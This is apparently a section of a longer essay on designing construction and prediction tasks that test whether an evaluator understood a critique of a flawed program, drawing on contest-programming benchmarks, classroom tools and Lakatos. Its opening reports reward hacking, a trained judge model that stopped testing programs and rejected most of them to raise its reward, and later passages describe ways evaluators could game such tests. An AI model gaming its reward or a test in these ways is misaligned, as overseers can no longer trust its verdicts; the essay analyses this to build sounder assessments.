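Language models can learn the same trick in training. For *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge programs written for programming contests. In one trial run, 85% of the programs were wrong, and they rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. Its reward rose while its use of tools to test the programs fell from 4.9 times per program to fewer than one. On a separate set of programs, only 56–58% of its verdicts were right. In the final version, a correct rejection alone earned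 0.05 out of a possible 1, and an input that broke the program earned another 0.75.

Guessing also works on harder questions with more possible answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked at how models reached their correct answers to difficult science questions. The share that came from shortcuts, mostly guessing a formula or the answer itself, ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. These are underestimates, because the detector misses some shortcuts. Shortcuts were rare on easy questions (2.2% of answers), so making a prediction task harder may encourage more guessing.

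### Inputs that programs often get wrong

Experienced programmers know that many programs fail on an empty list, a zero or the largest permitted number. An evaluator can try these without reading the critique or the code.

Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, tested how well 19 models find failing inputs with and without seeing the wrong program. Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 problems from the contest site Codeforces, with 200 wrong programs for each. In one task, the model sees only the problem and writes inputs, and its score is the share of wrong programs that fail on at least one input. In the other, it also sees one wrong program and writes a single input that should make it fail. Two experienced contestants also did both tasks for 20 of the problems.

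| | One input, program not shown | 20 inputs, program not shown | One input, program shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 82.6% | 41.6% |

Experts who had not seen the wrong programs made more than half of them fail with a single input. If a tester accepts any failing input for a program like these, a competent person who ignores the critique will pass about half the time with one try and almost always with 20. Seeing the program raised the experts' success to 93.3%, and only that increase is evidence that they understood anything about the particular program.

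Of the 19 models, 16 scored lower with the program shown than with one blind input. The programs shown were a selected sample of the wrong ones and may have been harder to break, so seeing them probably didn't make the models worse. Still, there's little sign that reading the code helped most of these models much. They date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models do far better.

Blind inputs work so well partly because most wrong programs are wrong in obvious or repetitive ways. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe each wrong program by the tests it fails, so a program that passes the first test and fails the next two becomes (0, 1, 1). They removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests. For each problem, they picked a varied set of programs whose patterns are linearly independent, meaning no pattern is a combination of the others.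 This left under 2% of the original submissions. The best test-writing method they tried caught only about 60% of the remaining programs. A tester could choose flaws in the same way, so that routine inputs are less likely to expose them.

### Random search

If the tester lets an evaluator keep submitting amounts until one fails, the evaluator can find a failing amount by guessing, without any idea how the program works. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and amounts up to 100, five random guesses include a failing amount 75% of the time, and ten do 94% of the time.

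The tester can make a failing input much harder to find by guessing if they choose coins on which the program rarely fails. With coins of 1, 20 and 361, it fails on only 31 of the amounts from 1 to 1,000, so five random tries have about a 15% chance of finding a failure. The smallest failing amount is 380, which the program pays with one 361 and nineteen 1s, although nineteen 20s would use one coin fewer. Someone who understands the flaw can find 380 directly by looking for an amount that divides exactly into 20s but leaves a lot of 1s after the 361.

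This doesn't help if the evaluator can write code, because a short script could quickly compare the program with an exhaustive search on all 1,000 amounts and list every failure. Without correct answers to compare with, the script could only detect crashes.

### Changing the numbers in the critic's example

The critic may illustrate the flaw with coins of 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6. Doubling everything gives coins of 2, 6 and 8 and the amount 12, which the program pays as 8+2+2 instead of 6+6. The answer looks new, but the program makes the same choices as before. Adding a coin of 100 to the original set works too, because the program never uses it to pay 6.

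Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained models to write tests. The model could see some example tests in the problem description and copy them, so the researchers gave no reward for a test identical to one of them. They call this filter "deliberately conservative", and it would let the doubled coins through.

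A marker could catch the doubling by dividing all the numbers by their largest common factor, which turns 2, 6, 8 and 12 back into 1, 3, 4 and 6. That wouldn't catch the unused coin of 100 or many other disguises. It is simpler for the tester to choose the coins and ask only for an amount, or for the critic to explain the flaw without giving an example.

### Why BugSpotter asks for two outputs

*BugSpotter* accepts an answer only if it gives a failing input and correctly states what the buggy program and a correct program would each output for it. In one exercise, the task is to add up the positive numbers in a list, but the program adds up the negative ones. It fails on every list that contains anything other than zeros, so finding a failing input takes no skill. For the list 1, −2, 3, the buggy output is −2 and the correct output is 4. A student who chooses this list will still fail if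 they think the program adds all three numbers, and so give 2 as the buggy output, or if they think the task is to add all three, and so give 2 as the correct output.

Two wrong answers to other exercises illustrate the requirements. In one exercise, the program averages rainfall values from a list ending in −999, but tries to divide by zero if the list has no valid values. A student submitted 1, 2, 3, −999 and gave 2.00 as the output of both the correct and the buggy program. Both programs do print 2.00, so the student hadn't found the bug. The other exercise asks whether a list has more positive or more negative numbers before the first 0. For the list 1, −2, 0, a student knew that the correct output was "Equal" but wrongly expected the buggy program to print "Negative".

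The researchers gave the exercises to 741 students near the end of an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Each student did one exercise for each of the three problems, randomly drawn from a set written partly by language models and partly by an instructor. On the model-written exercises, 67.2% of students succeeded on the sum problem, 40.5% on positive and negative numbers, and 39.2% on rainfall. Students did slightly better on the instructor's exercises, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

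These rates show that many beginners can't meet all three conditions, but not that the students who met them understood the bug. The researchers didn't compare success on the exercises with students' results in the rest of the course, which would have been a useful check.

Meeting all three conditions also doesn't prove that the student found the intended bug. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to write one bug per program, but two experts counted an average of 2.36 different bugs in each of its buggy versions of the rainfall program. The researchers selected the classroom exercises by hand, so extra bugs may not have affected the students.

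Asking for the correct output guards against mistaking a bug for intended behaviour, as AI models can do. In an example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a model made this mistake after seeing a buggy program, and wrote a test that required the answer "false" when the right answer was "true". An evaluator with the same misconception could still state the buggy output accurately.

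For stronger models, however, this requirement removes very few answers. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 173 programs that passed some tests but not all, and told them that each program had a bug. On average, the models gave a permitted input 86.4% of the time, a failing input 63.8% of the time, and a failing input with the correct output 61.3% of the time. They therefore gave the wrong output for only about 4% of the failing inputs they found. That share was about one in six for the two weakest models and zero for Claude Opus 4.6. The models didn't have to state the buggy output, which would have better tested whether they had followed the code.

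Being told that a bug exists also helps. Bansal and colleagues had the same models judge the programs without that hint. When a model failed to recognise a program as wrong, it still produced a failing input and the correct output 33.6% of the time once it was told there was a bug. Some of these successes may reflect a more careful second look rather than luck. But an evaluator learns from any critique that the program is wrong, even if the evaluator understands nothing else in it.

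### Handing the task to an AI tool

An evaluator can also get the whole answer from a tool. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system that takes a bug report and writes a test to trigger the bug. It is meant to weed out false reports, but an evaluator could paste in the critique and submit the resulting test without reading either. The researchers note that the model may produce something that only looks like a success, so somebody still has to run the test.

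In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for failing inputs on programs that had passed a weak set of tests but failed the official ones. Their system first repairs the software that checks whether an input is permitted and whether an output is correct. It then examines the program, runs small experiments on it, and writes inputs aimed at a suspected bug, along with very large or unusual ones. It can revise attempts that don't work.

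With DeepSeek V3.2 as its model, CodeHacker broke 64.8% of the programs, but only 23.8% with the model's reasoning switched off. Shi and colleagues conclude that finding these inputs takes reasoning and can't be done by guessing. The gap supports that conclusion, at least for subtle bugs. But the person who submits the input may not have done any of the reasoning.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5-mini:

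| Version of CodeHacker | Programs broken |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 51.4% |
| Without the analysis of the program | 49.9% |
| Without the large and unusual inputs | 50.1% |
| Without revising failed attempts | 46.6% |

Shi and colleagues say the analysis plays a "vital role", but that is hard to reconcile with a loss of 1.5 points. Revising failed attempts mattered about three times as much. A separate component for programs that use hashing (a way of turning long data into short codes) applied to only about 0.4% of the programs, but it broke all of them with known mathematical methods. A person could use the tool without knowing those methods existed.

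By October 2026, models could often find a failing input in one attempt without running any code. Deng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 this way on incorrect programs for the USA Computing Olympiad. It found failing inputs for 94% of the programs at the easier levels of the contest and 88% at the harder ones. It did the same for 67% of a set of programs from another site, where the standard tests had missed the bugs. If evaluators can use a tool like this, a failing input for a short contest program is almost no evidence of what they understood.

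When the evaluator is a model, letting it run code can help it break more programs without improving its judgement. Deng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B with and without code execution. On the harder olympiad programs, running code raised the share of wrong programs it broke from 22% to 46%, but the accuracy of its verdicts rose only from 64.6% to 65.3%. Two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 67%.

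### How often a wrong diagnosis comes with a failing input

The most direct measurement of false passes comes from the same project. The project's trained model, Arbiter, gave a verdict, an explanation of the bug and an input meant to trigger it. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the explanations. Among programs that compiled, the input worked in 71.6% of cases where the explanation was correct and 10.3% of cases where it was wrong or empty.

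If a correct explanation counts as understanding, these figures can replace the invented pass rates of 60% and 5% used earlier for the construction task. If the evaluator is initially as likely as not to understand the flaw, a pass raises that probability to 87%, compared with 92% using the invented rates, and a fail lowers it to 24%. Finding a failing input is therefore still good evidence of understanding.

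The measurement is limited because the programmers counted some explanations as correct even though they contained little information. Of the 163 correct explanations that identified a real bug, only 82.2% located its cause. Arbiter also had no critique to copy from, submitted only one input per program and received no feedback on whether that input had worked. A person with a critique, a tool or several attempts would probably produce more false passes.

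### Asking for a case that separates two flaws

If a program might have several bugs, the tester can ask for a case that reveals one and not another. Examplar, a tool for teaching programming, works in a similar way. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi (2019) presented it in *Executable Examples for Programming Problem Comprehension*. Before programming, students write examples, each consisting of an input and its correct output. Examplar uses the approach from the ECOOP and ISSTA talk to run these examples against hidden correct and wrong programs. The correct programs should pass every example, and each wrong program should fail at least one. The wrong programs contain mistakes that students are likely to make.

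*Making Hay from Wheats* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the median, the middle number in a sorted list.

| Student's example | Correct program | Returns the mean instead | Forgets to sort the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median of 1, 2, 3 is 2 | passes | passes | passes |
| The median of 1, 2, 6 is 2 | passes | fails (returns 3) | passes |
| The median of 2, 1, 3 is 2 | passes | passes | fails (returns 1) |

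All three examples are correct, but the first could come from a student who thinks the median is the mean. The second rules out that mistake and the third rules out forgetting to sort.

A tester could adapt this by adding a second program with a different flaw, such as one that looks for the fewest coins but won't use any coin value more than twice. The evaluator must find a case where the original coin program fails and the second one works. With coins of 1, 5 and 6, both programs fail on the amount 15, because the best payment is three 5s. Only the original fails on 10, which the second program correctly pays as 5+5. This test would catch an evaluator who had found a failure by accident, but not one who had doubled the critic's numbers, because the second program correctly pays 12 as 6+6 with coins of 2, 6 and 8.

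Another way to see which flaw an input reveals is to group wrong programs by the tests they fail, as in the bug-finding test in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026). A model writes up to five inputs from the problem alone and gets credit once for each group it exposes, even if several inputs reveal the same bug.

Wrenn and Krishnamurthi also hid nearly all of Examplar's output so that students couldn't enter deliberately wrong examples to learn what the correct program returns. A nonsense example such as "the median of 1, 2, 3 is 50" would make every wrong program fail, but the tool rejects it because the correct program fails it too. Prasad and colleagues found no clear attempts to cheat like this in the wrong examples they sampled. But the early examples didn't count towards students' grades, so students had little reason to try.

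In Examplar's first year, 67 students pressed its button 26,211 times, or about 390 times each over ten projects. On comparable assignments, the share of final test suites that contained an error or wouldn't run fell from 30.3% the year before to 6.7%. The share of correct programs rose from 63.2% to 68.2%, which could be chance (p = 0.086). Unlimited checking seems to help learning, but in a test it would allow the trial and error that a tester wants to prevent.

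The approach also depends on choosing realistic alternative flaws, which is difficult. Prasad and colleagues identified 28 likely misconceptions from students' wrong examples on two assignments. The course staff had anticipated only three of them, despite refining their wrong programs over several years. A tester should therefore collect real wrong answers before deciding which flaws evaluators are likely to confuse.

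### Setting the task

A good construction task for the coin program could start with the critic explaining the flaw without an example. The tester then fixes the coins as 1, 20 and 361 and asks for one amount up to 1,000 on which the program fails, along with the program's payment and a better one. The evaluator has a single attempt and can't use a computer. Doubling a familiar example won't produce the answer, and a lucky guess of 380 isn't enough, because the evaluator must also say that the program pays one 361 and nineteen 1s and that nineteen 20s would be better.

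Withholding the example and asking for both outputs have few drawbacks, but limiting attempts involves a trade-off, which the rates from Arbiter illustrate. If each attempt were independent, an evaluator with the wrong idea of the flaw would pass 42% of the time within five attempts, compared with 10.3% with one. A pass would then raise the probability of understanding from 50% to only 70%, but a fail would be almost conclusive evidence that the evaluator didn't understand, because nearly everyone with the right idea would have passed. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone with the wrong idea will tend to repeat it, so extra attempts probably have a smaller effect than this. A tester who mainly wants to avoid trusting people who don't understand should allow one or two attempts.

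Before using a flaw, the tester should run a few thousand random inputs to see how often they expose it. The benchmark in *Can Language Models Falsify?* has a filter against random tests for the same reason. It also makes sense to try the standard edge cases, since most random tests will miss a bug that appears only on an empty list, but an experienced programmer will find it.

An evaluator can still hand the task to an AI tool. If the evaluator is a person, the tester can supervise the test or, as Peh and colleagues do, take the AI away afterwards and ask about the submitted work. If the evaluator is an AI, the tester can switch off its ability to run code, but Claude Opus 4.8 found failing inputs for most of the olympiad programs without running code. The tester then has to read the model's reasoning to find out whether it used the critique or just worked through inputs until one failed.

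## Whether an evaluator who understands can fail the task

An evaluator can understand a flaw in a program and still fail a construction task. The task requires the evaluator to know what the program is supposed to do, locate the flaw, find a permitted input that triggers it, and work out what the program and a correct one would each do with that input. A critique helps with locating the flaw but not with the other steps.

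With coins of 1, 7 and 10, the coin program pays 14 as 10+1+1+1+1, when 7+7 would use fewer coins. One evaluator who has followed the critique submits the amount 14 with only the coins of 7 and 10. The program takes the 10 and gets stuck, which shows the flaw at its worst, but the marker refuses the input because the task guarantees a coin of 1. Another evaluator who has followed it submits 13, because the program has to add three 1s to the 10. But 10+1+1+1 is the best way to pay 13, since any payment without a 10 uses at least seven coins. A third correctly submits 14 but miscounts the program's coins as four. A marker who records only passes and fails can't distinguish these three evaluators from someone who didn't understand the critique at all.

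Small risks at each step add up. If an evaluator who understands the flaw has an independent 84% chance of completing each of the three remaining steps, they will pass only about 60% of the time. This matches the hypothetical pass rate used earlier for the construction task.

When Arbiter, the model from Deng and colleagues, explained a bug correctly, its input still failed to break the program 28.4% of the time. The rate is probably lower for evaluators who understand the bug, since some of those explanations contained so little detail that they may not show understanding. The two contestants in the experiment by Yang and colleagues failed on only 6.7% of the programs they saw. Even if they understood every flaw they failed to expose, the other steps stopped them on at most 6.7% of the programs.

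### Permitted inputs and very long ones

Contest problems often have strict rules about inputs, for example that a network must be connected or that a solution must exist. Shi and colleagues checked the tests in CodeContests, a collection of programming problems, and found that only 71.4% met the rules of their problem. For a few problems, checking inputs was so hard that people had to write or repair the checking software by hand.

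Most permitted inputs don't reveal a subtle bug. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) reports that random inputs often fail to separate correct programs from incorrect ones even after hundreds of runs.

Programs that are too slow are especially hard to expose. An evaluator may see that a program compares every item in a list with every other item, which fully explains why it is slow. To prove it, they need a list long enough to make the program exceed the time limit. A list of 100,000 items gives it about five billion pairs to compare, but is too long to type, so the evaluator has to write a second program to generate it. All 19 models that Yang and colleagues tested were worse at exposing slow programs than programs that gave wrong answers. Qwen3-32B, the best of them, exposed 52.2% of the programs with wrong answers and 21.2% of the slow ones. Some of the gap may exist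 because models did not notice that a program was slow.

### The REFUTE benchmark

In February 2025, *Can Language Models Falsify?* introduced REFUTE, a set of 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces that human experts had already broken. The researchers first removed 58 of 403 candidates (14%) because random tests could break them. A model receives the problem and the incorrect program, then writes a short program that prints an input. The model succeeds if the input obeys the problem's rules and makes the incorrect program give a different output from a hidden correct program.

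| Model | Problems it could solve, estimated from its rating | Broke, from a plain prompt | Broke, when able to run code | Broke, when shown a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.8% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no estimate | 8.0% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
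| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no estimate | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The headline was that the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke fewer than 9% of the programs even when it could run code, although its rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems. (It did slightly better without running code, by two programs.)

That comparison is only a rough one. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, so a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. The 48% is an expected score based on o3-mini's rating, and nobody counted how many of these problems it solved. The incorrect programs were also unusually hard to break, because the filter had removed the easy ones, whereas the 48% is for solving an average problem.

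A correct solution shows only what the output should be, and the model still has to work out where the incorrect program's output differs. This may be why a correct solution helped so little. The two programs may also use completely different methods. Someone could read the coin program alongside a correct program that builds up the best payment for every amount from 1 upwards, and still not see that the coin program fails on 14 with coins of 1, 7 and 10.

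A correct solution is much more useful when a model runs both programs on many inputs. When the researchers told models to search with partly random inputs, DeepSeek V3 broke 4.0% of the programs without the correct solution and 15.1% with it. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 4.0% to 9.9%, and Gemini from 3.7% to 7.7%. DeepSeek V3 is one of the weaker models in the table, but its 15.1% beat all of o3-mini's scores. Without a correct program, a model had to write its own, and some attempts failed because that program was wrong. Others failed because the input violated the problem's rules. An evaluator who understood the flaw could still fail at these later steps.

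REFUTE still isn't good evidence that evaluators who understand the flaw often fail. The prompts told the models that the program had a bug but not what it was, so many of the models may never have found it. An experiment could test this by giving the same models a correct critique of each program. A sharp rise in their scores would mean that locating the flaw was the main obstacle, while scores still near 9% would mean that the obstacle was finding the input or working out the outputs.

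### Scores since REFUTE

The REFUTE scores are now out of date, though *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) still cited them in October 2026 as evidence that models solve problems far better than they refute wrong solutions. That month, Deng and colleagues reported results for newer models on about 2,100 other incorrect programs. Claude Opus 4.8 found inputs that made 75.7% of them fail, and another model had the highest score, 81.5%. Both models had one attempt and couldn't run code.

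The programs most like those in REFUTE are the 1,046 whose bugs a site's standard tests had missed. The best model broke 77.0% of these, and Opus 4.8 broke 67%. These programs didn't go through REFUTE's filter against random tests, so they may be somewhat easier to break, but that can hardly explain a rise from 9% to 77%.

When the best models broke only one program in eleven, failing a construction task was almost no evidence about whether a model had understood the critique. Now, a frontier model that has read a correct critique and still can't break a short contest program probably hasn't understood it. But a pass is also less informative now, because these models can succeed without a critique.

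### Choosing questions that students can answer

Teachers can reduce false fails by choosing programs whose failing inputs aren't too hard to find. In 2023, Agarwal, Kumar and two colleagues tried to create Refute questions with a task that students can understand, an incorrect program that looks plausible, and a manageable search for a counterexample. They started with 13,847 runnable versions of students' code, which an automatic system had saved from six exercises in a 2015 C programming course. Of these, 10,574 failed at least one of the instructor's tests.

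A student program picked at random was rarely suitable. Many fail on any input, and nobody would mistake some of the others for correct programs. A teacher could not read through ten thousand programs to find the good ones, so Agarwal and colleagues built a filter that left a manageable number for a person to choose from. They then asked 56 instructors, tutors and teaching assistants whether the chosen programs were plausible and the search was reasonable. This is a sensible way to set questions, but it measures how difficult teachers expect a question to be. Experts are often poor judges of what beginners find hard, so a trial with students would be a better check.

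A working group that Kumar and colleagues set up in 2026 plans to run such trials. It distinguishes difficulty in the code from difficulty in the wording of the task. "Use the fewest coins" and "minimise the cardinality of the multiset of denominations" mean the same thing, but a student who understands the first may not understand the second. The group expects wording to matter particularly for Indian students who aren't fluent in the language of the task.

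The method is to write versions of a question that differ in one respect. Students might get the same program with a plainer description of the task, or the same description with a simpler program that behaves identically. If more students succeed when only the description is made plainer, the extra failures on the harder version had nothing to do with the flaw. So far the group has only a plan and some hypotheses. It aimed to collect data before December 2026 and present a draft framework at a conference on 3–5 December.

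The plan is less useful for testing evaluators in one respect, which is that the group counts searching for candidate inputs, and tracing the program on them, as difficulty in the code. Even when a program is easy to read, it can be hard to find an input that makes it fail. The coin program is only a few lines long, but with coins of 1, 20 and 361 it works for every amount below 380. A tester would want to vary the difficulty of the search separately, for instance by changing only the coins.

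### Rejecting a claim by correcting it

People sometimes reject a false claim by stating the true one instead of giving a counterexample. Alcock and Attridge (2023), in *Refutations and Reasoning in Undergraduate Mathematics*, gave three false statements to 173 students in a British university course. The students had to answer true or false and, if false, give "a counterexample or a brief reason".

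| Statement | Gave a counterexample | Gave only a corrected statement | Answered "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If *x* is less than 3, then 1/*x* is greater than 1/3 | 127 (73%) | 5 (3%) | 38 (22%) |
| For any two real numbers, the absolute value of their sum is less than the sum of their absolute values | 87 (50%) | 43 (25%) | 34 (20%) |
| A sequence is increasing if and only if every term is at least as large as the term two places before it | 37 (21%) | 72 (42%) | 35 (20%) |

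The first statement is easy to refute with a negative number such as −2. For the third, a student has to invent a whole sequence, such as 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6, which meets the condition even though it drops several times. Most students who rejected the third statement without a counterexample wrote instead that every term should be compared with the one immediately before it.

That is the correct definition, but it doesn't refute the original, because the same sequences can satisfy two different conditions. An evaluator could make the same mistake with the coin program by writing "it should compare every way of paying". That repair works for any set of coins, including 1, 5 and 10, where the program is never wrong, so it can't show that the program is wrong with any other set.

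Alcock and Attridge then showed the students a counterexample to each statement. For the sequence, 132 of the 173 (76%) accepted the counterexample as valid, though only 37 had produced one. Many of the students could apparently follow a counterexample they hadn't constructed. The gap is larger than the number who tried and failed, because the instructions let students give a reason instead of a counterexample, and some may have ticked "valid" without checking. The harder statements were also closer to definitions and theorems from the course, so students could more easily think of a correction.

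Not all of these students understood the logic. On each statement, 55% to 69% accepted both the counterexample and the correction as valid. When they had to choose the better answer about the sequence, 41% picked the correction. One student explained that "mathematicians like to generalise". Students who did better on a separate logic test were more likely to give counterexamples, although the correlation was only 0.27. So someone may give a correction instead of a counterexample because their logic is weak, a counterexample is hard to find, or the instructions are loose. A tester can at least remove the last cause by saying that only a failing input counts.

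### When the critique is false

A correct program has no failing input. If the task is to supply one, an evaluator who recognises that a critique of the program is false and an evaluator who believes it will both fail. Scoring the first evaluator as wrong penalises the best possible answer, which is that no such input exists. This matters in practice because the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment often objected to correct programs.

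Suppose a critic objects to the coin program with coins of 1, 4 and 7 because it pays 10 with a 7 and three 1s. The program does pay 10 this way, but 4+4+1+1 also takes four coins, and the program is right for every amount with these coins. Two 4s can become a 7 and a 1, four 1s can become a 4, and a 4 with three 1s can become a 7. None of these swaps adds a coin, and repeating them turns any payment into the program's. An evaluator who gives this reason has shown why the three 1s left after the 7 do no harm.

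With coins of 1, 4 and 6, however, the same critique is right, because the program pays 8 as 6+1+1 when 4+4 uses fewer coins. A tester could give both sets of coins with the same critique, and ask for a failing amount or a reason why none exists. An evaluator who has learned to distrust leftover 1s will look for a failing amount in both. A critique can also correctly identify a flaw that doesn't make the conclusion false, such as a flaw in a proof of a true theorem.

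Without such control cases, an evaluator can do well by believing every critic. Deng and colleagues point out that when every program in a test is wrong, always rejecting gives perfect verdicts. One small model, Qwen3.6-35B without tools, rejected 87.6% of the 1,046 programs that had passed standard tests, but broke only 10.9% of them. On the harder olympiad programs, some of which were correct, its verdicts were no better than rejecting everything, though its 87.6% rejection rate alone would have made it look perceptive.

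The tester should ask for a reason because failing to find a failing input is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a quarter of critiques are false, and an evaluator who understands finds a failing input 60% of the time when there is one. If that evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the critique is false is only 45%. For an evaluator who succeeds 95% of the time, it is 87%. It also makes sense to let evaluators answer "I don't know", so that those who gave up don't have to pretend they have a proof.

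Marking these answers takes more work than running a failing input. For the coin program, a computer can easily verify the answer "none exists" by checking every amount up to a limit. But a human or a trusted model still has to mark the reason, and markers can disagree about it, as they do about other explanations. Passing a set of tests also isn't enough to make a program a safe control case. Deng and colleagues describe two programs that passed the official tests but failed on a newly constructed input. A tester who used one of them as a control would have marked a correct answer as wrong.

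The penalties also need thought. In one training run, Deng and colleagues added a penalty for accepting incorrect programs. On the harder problems, 81.0% of the programs the model accepted were then correct, up from 77.8%, but it accepted 62.9% of the correct programs, down from 76.7%. Human evaluators might react similarly. If a test penalizes wrongly answering "none exists" far more than wrongly believing the critic, siding with the critic is safer when in doubt, and a test of understanding shouldn't encourage that.

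### Prediction without the search

In a prediction task, the tester supplies the cases, so nobody has to search for a failing input, or fails because their input wasn't permitted or they looked in the wrong place. This would help students who couldn't finish a BugSpotter exercise because they never found a suitable input, though not those who misread the task or the code. A prediction task also suits false critiques better, since "it works on all of these" is a possible answer.

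Evaluators who understand a flaw can still make mistakes when they work out the outputs. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested four models on predicting what programs do with a given input. The models succeeded more than 85% of the time on every type of input, but failed about twice as often on edge cases as on ordinary ones. Flaws are often in edge cases, so a prediction task will tend to include the inputs where mistakes are most likely. An evaluator with an independent 90% chance of getting each case right would get all six cases right only 53% of the time. Accepting five out of six raises that evaluator's pass rate to 89%, but it also raises the pass rate of someone who tosses a coin for each case from 1.6% to 11%, unless the tester also asks for the outputs.

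The same results show that when the task supplies the cases, an evaluator who can trace code accurately can work through each one by hand and ignore the critique. In a construction task, the evaluator must first find an input to trace, and knowing the flaw helps them decide where to look. A supplied list containing 13, 14 and 15 gives away part of this by showing which amounts are worth examining.

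A prediction task also needs a tester who knows the right answers. A failing input can be useful without one, because it may prove to people who didn't already know it that the program is wrong. A correct prediction only matches what the tester already knew, so it can measure the evaluator's understanding but gives no new evidence that the program is wrong.

A tester who knows the answers can follow up with the prediction task when an evaluator fails to construct an input. For example, the tester could ask the evaluator who submitted 13 with coins of 1, 7 and 10 to predict what the program does on 15 and 17. If they answer that the program wastes coins on 15, because 7+7+1 uses fewer than a 10 and five 1s, but correctly pays 17 as 10+7, their mistake was probably in the search. If they expect it to waste coins on 17 as well, they probably haven't understood that the program fails only when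 a payment with fewer coins exists.

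## Flaws in arguments that cannot be run

When an evaluator says that the coin program uses more coins than necessary to make 15, a tester can run the program to check. A tester can't run a proof, a newspaper column or a plan for an experiment, but can still set prediction and construction tasks. The evaluator then has to produce something other than a program input, such as a case in which one step of a proof fails.

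### Refuting a step and refuting the conclusion

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) used the term *global counterexample* for an example that refutes the conclusion of a proof, and *local counterexample* for one that refutes a step. The conclusion may still be true after a local counterexample.

He illustrates this with a formula of Euler's about solids with flat faces. If you take the number of corners, subtract the edges and add the faces, you get 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In Lakatos's dialogue, a teacher offers this proof:

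1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. With one face gone, the total should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds an edge and a face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either a face and one edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as it should.

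A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube takes away only a face. That refutes step 3, but the cube still obeys the formula, so the counterexample is only local. Another pupil suggests a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. This counterexample is global, and it is also local because the solid's surface won't stretch flat, which refutes step 1.

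The teacher repairs step 3 by removing triangles only from the boundary of the flattened sheet. An evaluator who has learned only that removing triangles from the middle is a problem would accept this repair. But the pupil finds an order of removal that follows the new rule and still fails. The eighth removal takes away a face and two edges but no corner, which leaves two separate triangles and a total of 2.

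A flawed proof of a true theorem has only local counterexamples, which refute a step but not the conclusion. If the tester asks for a case where the conclusion fails, even an evaluator who understands the flaw can't find one. Suppose someone argues that the coin program always uses the fewest coins when the coins are 1, 5 and 10. Their reasoning is that taking the largest coin leaves the smallest remainder, and a smaller amount never needs more coins than a larger one. The conclusion is true, but the claim about smaller amounts is false, since 4 needs four coins and 5 needs only one.

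The task therefore has to ask for a counterexample to the disputed step of the proof, such as two amounts where the smaller one needs more coins. Guessing is a risk here too, because 13 of the 45 pairs of amounts from 1 to 10 are correct answers. The tester can also ask whether the program ever fails with these coins. An evaluator who says yes has mistaken a flaw in the proof for a flaw in the program.

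Sometimes a global counterexample refutes none of the stated steps. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains that the proof must then depend on a hidden assumption, which somebody has to find and state. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) describes the general procedure as going back through the proof to find the "guilty lemma" (a lemma is a smaller claim that a proof relies on). As with a failing input, an evaluator can find a global counterexample without knowing what is wrong with the proof, so the tester should also ask for the faulty step.

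### Building a parallel argument

Everyday arguments seldom have numbered steps. In *Logical Analogies*, Govier (1985) describes another way to refute them, which she calls refutation by logical analogy. The critic builds a second argument of the same form, with true premises and a plainly false conclusion. This shows that the form doesn't guarantee the original argument's conclusion either.

In one of her examples, the writer Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts had begun with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied with a parallel argument about water.

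| | Original argument | Parallel argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Nearly all heroin addicts smoked marijuana first | Nearly all heroin addicts drank water first |
| Conclusion | Marijuana leads many people to heroin | Water leads many people to heroin |

The flaw is that the premise leaves out everyone who smoked marijuana, or drank water, and never used heroin. An evaluator who sees this can build a new parallel, perhaps about bank robbers who ate bread as children. But one who has read Heidelberger's reply can do the same without seeing the flaw, by replacing "water" with "bread", much as they could double the numbers in a critic's coin example. It is harder to fake an answer when asked what evidence would fix the argument. One good answer is a comparison showing that people who smoke marijuana take up heroin more often than otherwise similar people who don't.

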